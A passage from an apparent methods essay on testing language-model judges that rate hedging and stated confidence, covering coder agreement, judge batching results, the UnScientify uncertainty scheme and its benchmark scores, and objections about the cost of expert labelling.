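Some teams have done parts of this. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) had three expert coders and eleven others rate how assertive texts sound, and published the guidelines for rating. The 800 texts come in equal shares from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and science communication. Individual coders' ratings correlated with the average rating at about 0.7.

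That figure may overstate the agreement, because a coder's own rating is normally part of the average. With two coders per text, even unrelated ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.7. The inflation is smaller with more coders. Correlating one coder's ratings with the average of the others' would avoid the problem.

Gani and colleagues used these ratings to check their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on longer texts. For short answers, they inserted phrases from a public survey of probability words and compared the judge's scores with the survey values.

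| Judge and set-up | Correlation, short answers | Correlation, longer texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one text at a time | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 texts at a time | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one text at a time | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 texts at a time | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Batching hardly affected the larger model, but it nearly doubled the smaller model's correlation on short answers and lowered it on longer texts. A check on a judge therefore applies only to the set-up tested.

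The judge's instructions also contain a conflict that matters for scientific text. They rank "likely" above "probable", but one worked example gives 0.689 to a sentence saying that somebody was "probably" born in a French town, while another gives 0.267 to a biology sentence saying that certain losses are "likely to play key roles" in evolution. The biology rating may reflect something besides the hedge, but the instructions don't explain the rating.

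The evaluation also needs a rule for scoring refusals. The instructions give the top score to an answer that avoids the question, while *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* treats a refusal as a confidence of 0, so two evaluations could place the same "I can't say" at opposite ends of the scale.

Liu and Cohan tested whether their results depended on how often a hedge had to appear before they counted it. Their main conclusions held when they raised the minimum from 10 uses to 20, 50 and 100, but some individual figures moved noticeably. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measure of how much confidence varies between hedges fell from 0.29 to 0.18 at a minimum of 50, then rose to 0.25 at 100. They also repeated the analysis without unhedged sentences and with a different prompt. They did not vary scope, because their method assigns the confidence of the whole sentence to the one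 hedge in it.

None of these evaluations seems to have tested its judge on BioScope, GENIA-MK or a newer corpus of scientific uncertainty. Rabaey and colleagues come closest to a biomedical check. Six doctors compared hedges from real X-ray reports, but only for strength. Running a judge on the older corpora would be an easy first test of whether it can follow written rules for cues, scope and source. Good results would need to be confirmed on new text, because the corpora have been public for years and the judge's training data may include their labels.

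### A newer scheme for scientific uncertainty

The 2025 annotation model by Ningrum and colleagues is one candidate for such a test. It counts a sentence as uncertain if it explicitly expresses missing knowledge, insufficient knowledge or a lack of precision. Two trained annotators, working separately with a codebook, decided whether each sentence was uncertain, marked the words that made it so, and recorded whether the uncertainty belonged to the article's authors, an earlier study or both. They settled most differences by discussion, and a third person resolved the rest.

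The source label would be useful for testing a judge, but Ningrum and colleagues report no figure for annotator agreement, so we can't tell how close a program comes to the limit set by human disagreement. The corpus also leans towards social science, which supplies 621 of its 975 sentences. It probably contains few unusual hedges, because the team found 880 of the sentences by searching for known cue words and only 95 by reading whole articles.

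Ningrum and colleagues sort the marked phrases into twelve groups, some of which go well beyond hedging. One group covers disagreement, with the example "In contrast to previous studies, our results did not show a significant effect". Researchers who write that sentence may be quite sure of their result. Another group covers findings that may not apply to other populations. These labels help map what is unknown in a field, but a team scoring stated confidence would have to leave such groups out or score them separately.

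Their program, UnScientify, works in four steps:

1. It cleans the text and replaces every citation with a standard marker.
2. It searches for 89 patterns that combine words with grammatical features.
3. It cancels a match if the rest of the sentence removes the uncertainty, as in "The high correlations scores confirm hypothesis H3".
4. It uses citations, names and phrases such as "our study" to decide whose uncertainty it is.

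The third step depends on fine distinctions. "No evidence to support this hypothesis" cancels a match, while "no consistent evidence for a causal relationship" is an example of uncertainty. The distinction is defensible because inconsistent evidence leaves the question open, but a judge model's instructions would need to state it explicitly.

The table compares UnScientify with some of the other systems the team tested. Precision and recall are for uncertain sentences.

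| System | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnScientify | 0.712 | 0.956 | 0.808 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the corpus | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4, best prompt and setting | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.738 |
| Llama 2 7B, same prompt | 0.446 | 1.000 | 0.446 |

UnScientify beat RoBERTa by about nine sentences. Its patterns also came from annotated sentences, and if those overlap with the test sentences, the comparison favours it. Llama 2 labelled nearly every sentence uncertain, which gave it perfect recall but made its labels useless. The team had not yet formally evaluated the fourth step, the most distinctive part of the scheme, so it has no published score.

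GPT-4's low score is weak evidence about a current judge with full instructions, because GPT-4 is several generations old and received a short definition of uncertainty instead of the codebook. Its inconsistency is more informative. Even with its best prompt and setting, it gave 98 of the 975 sentences different labels across three runs. Any report should include how consistently the judge labels the same sentences across runs, which is easy to measure.

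### Objections and replies

Rules and labels made for biologists' research articles may not fit chat answers. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Vincze and colleagues cite a team that used BioScope to train a program for finding negated text in product reviews, and take this as a sign that the corpus is useful in other fields. But in *InterView-C*, a negation detector trained on BioScope's abstracts found only 42% of the negation cues in survey interviews, and one trained on its full papers found 16%, while one trained on the interviews found 89%. The interviews are in German and the test contained just 38 cues, so the change of language and chance may account for some of the gap.

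This is a good reason to test a detector trained on articles before using it on chat. It is a weaker objection to the proposal, which borrows the procedure and asks people to label new text. Some rules would still have to change, because chat models write "if I recall correctly", which a biologist would rarely put in a paper, and give advice like "you should ask your pharmacist", which may or may not imply doubt. The readers should collect such cases in a pilot round and add them to the guidelines before labelling the main sample.

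Expert labelling is expensive, and evaluations have to be repeated whenever a new model appears, but people need to label only the sample that tests the judge. If 300 answers contain three claims each, and two readers each spend two minutes per claim, the work takes 60 hours, which a research group or a hospital could manage. If the judge then matches the settled labels on 90% of the 900 claims, the margin of error is about two percentage points, or somewhat more because claims from the same answer are related.

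Much of the work also doesn't require biomedical expertise. A trained reader can mark "may" without knowing what CYP3A4 does, and for patient information, patients are the right people to judge how strong a hedge sounds. The judge costs little. Rabaey and colleagues paid about 4.5 cents per finding to have language models place 2,066 findings in their ranking. New models will need new checks, since their phrasing may differ, but later teams can reuse the guidelines and much of the labelled text.

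The strongest objection to the proposal is that judge models may already interpret hedges well enough. They probably do on short answers with one hedge each, since Liu and Cohan's judge found every hedge in the sample they labelled, and Gani's ratings followed the survey closely. The correlation of 0.63 on longer texts is also better than it looks, because individual human coders reached only about 0.7 on the same collection. Current models may well do better than the Gemini models in these tests.

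However, those checks cover only finding a hedge and rating its strength. None of them measured scope, which caused the largest drop in the worked answer. A judge could rate the strength of "may" correctly and still wrongly apply it to the enzyme. If the 300 labelled answers show that a current model can already avoid such mistakes, the team can leave the rest of the labelling to the judge.
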